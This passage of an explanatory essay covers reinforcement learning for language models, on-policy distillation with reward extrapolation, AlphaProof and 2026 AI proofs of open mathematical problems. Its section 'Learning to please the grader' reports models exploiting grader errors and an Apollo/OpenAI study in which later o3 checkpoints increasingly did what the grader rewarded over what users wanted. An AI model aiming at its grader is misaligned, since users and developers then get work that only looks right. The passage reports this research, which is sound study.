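Another difference is that a self-play opponent improves with the player, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on a fixed set of questions. Once the model could reliably solve a question, it had nothing more to learn from that question.

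### Does the training add new ability?

A model's average accuracy can rise because it has learned to solve new problems, or because it now reliably solves problems it used to solve occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate these explanations with pass@k. They count a problem as within reach of the starting model, or *base model*, if that model solves it at least once in several hundred attempts.

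Trained models solved more problems than the base models when each model had one attempt, but the base models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. The same pattern appeared in programming and in problems with pictures. In one training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

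An example shows how both can happen. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 5% of the time. Training raises its success rate to 60% on seven of them and lowers it to zero on the other three. With one attempt per problem, average accuracy rises from 5% to 42%. With 100 attempts per problem, the base model solves about 99% of the problems and the trained model only 70%. The base model solves more problems than the trained model from 24 attempts onward.

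Yue and colleagues also found that the problems the trained model solved were nearly a subset of those the base model could solve. The base model assigned fairly high probabilities to the trained model's answers, though they checked this on only two problems. The researchers concluded that the base model sets an upper bound on what current training can achieve. By contrast, a student distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its own base model at every number of attempts.

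#### Lucky guesses

Pass@k counts any right answer, even one reached by faulty reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore uses a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which requires both the reasoning and the answer to be right. A separate 8-billion-parameter model checks the reasoning several times. The paper compares a 32-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning, and the results differ from those under ordinary pass@k. The base model often reached right answers through flawed reasoning.

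Yue and colleagues had anticipated this objection and checked solutions to the hardest problems by hand. Of the 25 grade-school math problems that the base model solved less than 5% of the time, 24 had at least one sound solution, as did five of six clear cases on the AIME. Both findings can be true, since a model may usually guess and still occasionally reason correctly. The hand checks cover few problems, and an automatic judge makes mistakes. Guessing can't easily explain the programming results, because code has to pass a whole set of tests.

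#### Longer training and new combinations

*ProRL* (2025), by researchers at Nvidia, reports the opposite result for longer training. They ran reinforcement learning for more than 2,000 steps on a varied set of tasks, and the resulting 1.5-billion-parameter model solved some problems that the starting model had failed in every attempt.

A model that fails every attempt at a problem may still be able to solve it. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts on average, 256 attempts will all fail about 97% of the time. Training that raises the success rate to one in two has, strictly speaking, only made an existing solution more likely, but for anyone using the model the ability is new.

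*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025) avoids some of this ambiguity by using invented functions. The researchers first taught a model individual functions, then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined two of them. The model learned to handle pairs it had not practised, and then combinations of more than two functions, which it could not have done by memorising combinations. Imitation training on the same data did not have this effect.

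STaR's arithmetic experiment suggests how such abilities can build up. GPT-J initially added two-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time and almost never got longer ones right. Without the hints, it generally learned each length only after learning the one before. In a later test with hints, it correctly added many nine- and ten-digit numbers, although it had never trained on numbers that long. Success on easier problems made harder ones possible, so the original model's success rate poorly predicted what it could learn through training.

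The dispute continued into 2026, when *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* sided with ProRL, arguing that training with a curriculum, which controls the order of the problems, can improve a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model.

Yue and colleagues' measurements still hold for the models they tested. Ordinary training on a fixed set of questions can make a model more reliable while narrowing the range of problems it can solve. Their claim that the base model sets an upper bound is weaker, because it depends on the length of the training, the choice of problems and the number of attempts. They left open whether a model with more training could eventually overtake the base model.

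### On-policy distillation: grading the student's own attempts

Checking an answer gives only one reward for a text that may run to thousands of tokens. A stronger model can give more detailed feedback. Ordinary distillation trains the student on answers that the teacher wrote, whereas in *on-policy distillation* the student writes the answer and the teacher grades every token. As in DAgger, the student gets feedback on the situations that its own choices lead to.

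The grade for each token is

log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability).

Suppose the student gives a token a 40% probability and writes it. If the teacher gives that token 80%, the grade is log 2 = +0.69 and the student becomes more likely to write it again. If the teacher gives it 10%, the grade is −1.39 and the student becomes less likely to write it. Once their probabilities match, every grade is zero, so perfect training would produce an exact copy of the teacher.

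Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, changed the target so that training continues past this point. Their method, generalised on-policy distillation (G-OPD), compares the teacher with a *reference* model, usually the student before training. *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026) writes the grade for each token as

λ × log(p_T / p_ref) − log(p_S / p_ref),

where p_T, p_ref and p_S are the probabilities that the teacher, the reference and the student give to the token. The first part rewards tokens that the teacher favours more than the reference does. The second discourages the student from moving away from the reference. When λ = 1, the reference cancels out and the formula becomes ordinary on-policy distillation. When λ is between 0 and 1, the student ends up between the reference and the teacher. When λ is above 1, it continues past the teacher in the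 same direction, which Yang and colleagues call *reward extrapolation*, or ExOPD.

For a complete answer, the ideal student has a probability proportional to

p_T × (p_T / p_ref)^(λ − 1).

Suppose a problem has two possible answers, one right and one wrong. The reference gives the right answer 20% of the time and the teacher 50%. With λ = 1.25, the student gives it about 59% of the time. If the teacher's training had instead made a mistake more common, from 20% to 50%, extrapolation would raise its rate to about 59% too.

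Extrapolation works best when the teacher is a copy of the student trained further with reinforcement learning, because the difference between the two models then reflects what the teacher learned from checked answers. If the teacher had reached the best trade-off between its reward and a penalty for moving away from the reference model, extrapolating with λ = 1.25 would have the same ideal result as training with a penalty 20% smaller. The student can then outperform the teacher because the penalty kept the teacher from reaching a higher reward.

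Yang and colleagues tested this with a 4-billion-parameter model. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning on mathematics and another on programming, then used each to teach the original. The scores are averages over four mathematics competitions and three programming tests.

| Model | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 15.4% | 52.4% |
| Teacher | 46.0% | 61.2% |
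| Student, ordinary on-policy distillation | 46.5% | 60.8% |
| Student, λ = 1.25 | 48.0% | 62.1% |

Ordinary distillation roughly reproduced the teacher's performance, while extrapolation gained 2 points in mathematics and about 1 in programming. Another 100 steps of reinforcement learning brought the mathematics teacher to 46.9%, a smaller gain than the student made in 50 steps of distillation. A single student trained on both teachers also beat each of them in its own subject, scoring 47.7% in mathematics and 62.0% in programming. The gains are modest, and extrapolating further, at λ = 1.5, lowered performance and could make training unstable.

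Much larger teachers stayed ahead of their students. A teacher with 30 billion parameters scored 59.7% in mathematics, while its 4-billion-parameter student scored 42.6% with ordinary distillation and 45.3% with extrapolation. The student with the weaker teacher had scored higher, at 48.0%. When teacher and reference differ in size, the gap between them reflects more than the teacher's reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues got better results by using an earlier version of the teacher as the reference, but developers do not always have access to one.

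### A larger teacher inside the same model

*A Stronger Teacher Within* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to make a stronger teacher without a second, larger model. The method uses *mixture-of-experts* models, which contain many small sub-networks called experts and use only a few of them for each token. Using more experts gives the model more computation, but simply switching them on makes it worse because they have not been trained to work together.

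The researchers therefore made a copy that used more experts and repaired it by on-policy distillation, with the original model as the teacher. They then improved the copy by reinforcement learning on checked answers. Finally, the improved copy taught the original by reward extrapolation. The original still used its usual number of experts, so running it took no more compute than before.

The largest gain came with Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose average score in mathematics rose from 37.6% to 59.8%. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the original model reached 53.3%. Across four models and three subjects, the method beat direct reinforcement learning by 0.6 to 6.5 points. Chen and colleagues report that the final student often outperformed the copy that taught it, even though that copy used more experts.

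This is similar to AlphaGo Zero, where extra computation produced a better teacher and training moved part of the benefit into a network that uses less computation. But search in Go helps as soon as the network can guide it, whereas the extra experts here became useful only after training, and much of the improvement came from checked answers. Reinforcement learning raised the repaired copies' mathematics scores by 3.2 to 22.1 points.

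### Learning to please the grader

A student trained on grades learns to get good grades, which may not be what its developers wanted. DeepSeek graded reasoning tasks with fixed rules because its models had exploited learned reward models in long training runs. For qualities such as helpfulness, where no rule was available, it used a reward model in only the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. More steps risked the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues had measured in best-of-N.

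Reward extrapolation has the same weakness, although its grader is a comparison between two models. Yang and colleagues suggest that when λ is large, the student learns to produce tokens whose probability is far higher under the teacher than under the reference model, even when the difference is an accident of training. Their students also wrote longer answers as λ rose, possibly because the implicit reward tends to be higher for longer answers.

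In these cases, the student exploits errors in the grade. A model could also learn to work out what its grader rewards and aim for that. Ordinary tests cannot easily detect this, because a right answer usually satisfies both the grader and the user. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (July 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested for it using versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run. They taught each version that its grader rewarded one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more likely to do what the grader rewarded.

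The run included no safety training, so the result does not show how a released model would behave. It does show that training meant to make a model more capable can also move it towards what its grader rewards. If the grader is a proof checker and the user wants a valid proof, satisfying the grader rarely conflicts with what the user wants. If the grader is a person or a model that can be fooled, a rising score may partly measure how well the student has learned to satisfy the grader.

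## Proofs of open mathematical problems in 2026

In 2026 language models proved theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove. Mathematicians were the models' teachers, since the models were trained on their papers, textbooks and worked problems. But that training text could not contain solutions to open problems, so the models could not have copied the proofs from it.

OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models produced the best-known proofs, have published little about how they trained those models. Google DeepMind has published the method by which an earlier system, AlphaProof, learned from a proof checker.

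### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind (2024) announced AlphaProof in July 2024, and *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes how it works. AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from its axioms and results it has already accepted.

AlphaProof treats proving a theorem as a single-player game. The position is what remains to be proved, and each move is a step of the proof. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, the program might first write the numbers as 2a and 2b. It then has to show that 2a + 2b is twice a whole number, and it finishes by giving that number, a + b.

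The network first learned to imitate proofs that people had written in Lean. It then improved through AlphaZero's loop of search and training. Proving a theorem involves no opponent, but one step can split a goal into several cases that all need proofs, so a branch of the search is only as promising as its hardest case.

People have written too few problems in Lean to give a theorem-proving program enough practice. Hubert and colleagues therefore used a language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements. Some translations were wrong, but a mistranslated problem is usually still a statement that is either true or false, so the program can practise proving or disproving it.

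AlphaProof tries both to prove and to disprove each statement. For example, the claim that n² + n + 41 is always prime holds for every n from 0 to 39 but is disproved by n = 40, which gives 41². Lean can check a disproof as reliably as a proof, and the network learns from both. The statements therefore don't need to come with solutions or labels saying whether they are true.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof continues to train after it receives the problem. It generates many variants of the target problem and applies reinforcement learning to them. If the target is an inequality about any list of numbers, one variant might allow only two numbers and another might assume that all the numbers are equal. Easier variants give the program some successes to learn from, and what it learns can help it solve the target.

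At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved a fourth, and their combined score was equivalent to a silver medal. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand. Some solutions took up to three days, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard a year later.

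The people who set Olympiad problems already know the solutions, so AlphaProof had not gone beyond its human teachers. According to Nature Asia (2025), Hubert and colleagues acknowledged that AlphaProof has limitations on other kinds of difficult problems.

### The unit distance problem

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős. In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with one unit between neighbours has nearly 2n such pairs, so a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 points has 1,998,000. Erdős showed that a differently scaled grid has slightly more, and conjectured that no arrangement does much better. Specifically, he conjectured that for every fixed δ above zero, the maximum number of pairs is below n^(1+δ) once n is large enough.

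The model found arrangements that exceed this limit for some fixed δ. The difference can be tiny at ordinary sizes. If δ were 0.01, the number of points would have to grow by a factor of 10^100 for the number of pairs per point to grow tenfold. But Erdős's conjecture ruled out such growth for any fixed δ above zero.

OpenAI documented this result better than most. *OpenAI Model’s Proof of Erdős Unit Distance Problem* (2026) links to the proof, a companion paper by outside mathematicians and an abridged version of the model's reasoning. OpenAI says the model solved the problem autonomously. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers, whom OpenAI had asked for comment, thought no earlier AI-generated proof came close to the standard of this one.

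### The Unique Games Conjecture

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. One paper proves Subhash Khot's 2002 Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions.

A *unique game* is a puzzle in which each variable takes one of a fixed set of colours and each rule links two variables, so that the colour of either determines the colour of the other. A rule might require y to be blue if x is red, green if x is blue, and red if x is green. If some colouring satisfies all the rules, you can easily find one by trying each colour for one variable and following the rules to the others. The conjecture concerns puzzles where a few rules have to fail. For any small ε, given enough colours, it would be NP-hard to distinguish puzzles where some colouring satisfies at least a share 1 − ε of the rules from puzzles where no colouring satisfies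 more than a share ε. With ε = 0.01, these shares are 99% and 1%. NP-hard means at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method.

The result settles many other questions, including how closely Max-Cut can be approximated. Max-Cut is the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A standard method always gets at least 87.8% of the maximum. Because the conjecture is true, guaranteeing any higher percentage is NP-hard.

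The proof came with a Lean-checked version. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the first reactions of Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". In this field, a code represents a variable's colour as a long string of bits, so that a test can detect most faulty strings by reading only a few bits. The new code differs from the two that Moshkovitz named as familiar, the long code and the short code.

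According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), three computer scientists hurried to publish their own milestone result when they heard rumours of the AI proof.

*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the October results each came from one prompt to one AI agent. For those results, people mainly chose the problem and wrote the prompt. But OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results, so outsiders cannot check how much guidance the other prompts contained.

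### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spaced. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, every zero is a complex number with a real part between 0 and 1. The hypothesis is that this real part is always exactly ½.

One of OpenAI's October papers had already proved that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) explains that the number of primes below x therefore differs from its predicted value by at most roughly x^(7/8). Under the Riemann hypothesis, the difference is at most roughly √x. For x = 10^16, ignoring smaller factors, the hypothesis lowers the limit from 10^14 to 10^8.

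Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a proof of the full hypothesis with the company's model Claude and released it on 20 November. Anthropic had earlier asked Claude to resolve the hypothesis, but Claude produced a more limited result about the zeros, which Alpöge and a colleague then examined.

By Alpöge's account, he had seen two ideas work together in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the corresponding setting for the real problem. He wrote that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". The argument builds on Sergei Stepanov's proof of a similar statement about function fields, a different kind of number system. Stepanov used functions that equal zero several times at the same point, and whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to this. Claude suggested building one from a long chain of *theta lifts*, operations that turn one highly symmetric function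 into another. For a sum over the numbers up to X, the chain would have √X links, or 1,000 for a sum up to a million. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians. He also wrote that he had not yet mastered much of the mathematics in the finished proof.

Alpöge released the proof only as 17 million lines of Lean code. No person could read that much in a day, but the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Lean can check that a proof is valid, but not that the theorem is the intended one. If someone defined the zeta function wrongly, Lean could accept a valid proof of an irrelevant statement. The community therefore took the statement from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts had already examined it. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Dozens of people compiled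 the code, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran four further checks on all 175,187 files and found no errors. The theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. A shorter version of 76,000 lines followed on 25 November and also passed. Understanding the proof is taking longer than checking it. Rubinstein's guide for human readers, written with the help of three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still relied on 13 statements that it did not prove.

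### What is known about the mechanism

More has been published about the search for proofs than about the model's training. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the October results to an unreleased model and says the average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, but it does not describe how the company trained the model. Leech and colleagues report that the model attempted about 4,000 problems, so the 372 results give a success rate of about 9%, counting partial solutions.

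OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, took far more search, using 10,000 agents. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning that he and Alpöge were using a particular method on a related problem. OpenAI denies this. The dispute affects how much of the result can be credited to the model, because knowing which approach is promising can save a great deal of search.

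The proofs also show what the models learned from their teachers. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer recognises a favourite trick in two of OpenAI's solutions, to problems that he says "could not be farther apart". The trick replaces a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of long-run averages. This resembles the way a student can combine facts that different teachers know, except that here the student combines methods, which nobody had tried on these problems. The new code in the Unique Games proof is harder to explain as a combination of known methods, at least until people understand where it came from.

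Reinforcement learning on checked answers probably gave the models much of their skill. DeepSeek had left proofs out of its training because they were hard to check, but Lean removes that obstacle. AlphaProof shows that training on checked proofs works. The average October result took only modest computation, which also suggests that the model already had much of the necessary ability before it started on a problem. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a comparison that separates the effect of this training from the effects of a larger model, better pre-training text or longer reasoning.

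In 2023, Cunningham could find no model that could reliably answer a precise question that no person could. The results come close to that standard, since nobody had answered these questions before. However, the October model succeeded about 9% of the time, so it was not reliable, and a proof checker was useful partly because it could identify the successes.

### Counting the solved problems

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a whole year was four. The AI results behind this wave include some by people who relied heavily on AI, so the count does not measure what models can do alone.

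In August, Gowers had observed that the most notable results from language models tended to be examples or counterexamples. The unit distance result fits this pattern. A plausible reason is that a single construction can refute a conjecture, while a proof has to cover every case.

djbinder found no sign that AI is mainly good at counterexamples. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, they made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the previous decade. The October release is similar, with 78 counterexamples among 372 results, or 21%. Gowers was describing a smaller set of results from before that release, so his observation may have been accurate at the time.

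### Work without a proof checker

These counts cover precisely stated questions with checkable answers. Results are weaker on work that can't be checked this way. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI (November 2026) gave six recent models tasks from its own work, and its staff graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks.

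In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also rated their own output above better human work. A model that does this cannot improve much by drafting several reports and choosing the best, because its generation–verification gap is small or even negative.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. The October release contains some evidence of this gap within mathematics. Lean confirmed the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, but Moshkovitz found the paper almost impossible to read without AI help and many of its citations irrelevant. Lean cannot check whether an explanation is clear or a citation useful. Wen and colleagues' automated researchers showed a similar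 gap, doing far better on a task with unlimited scoring than in a realistic setting.

The gap may also be temporary. Finding a proof is itself partly open-ended, because Lean can reject an invalid step but cannot identify which of the many valid steps will help complete the proof. A model that finds long proofs must have learned some judgement about which steps to try, and that judgement might carry over to other kinds of research. Past estimates of what models lack have also gone out of date quickly. In an interview with Epoch AI before the 2026 proofs, the mathematician Daniel Litt said that models had not really solved problems that required creativity. Even in Epoch AI's own tests, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

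The evidence for a gap between mathematics and open-ended work is stronger than the evidence that the gap is growing. Epoch AI tested its six models at about the same time, so its results cannot show whether open-ended work is improving more slowly than mathematics. Giving the same tasks to each new generation of models would help answer that, as long as people who know the work continue to grade it.
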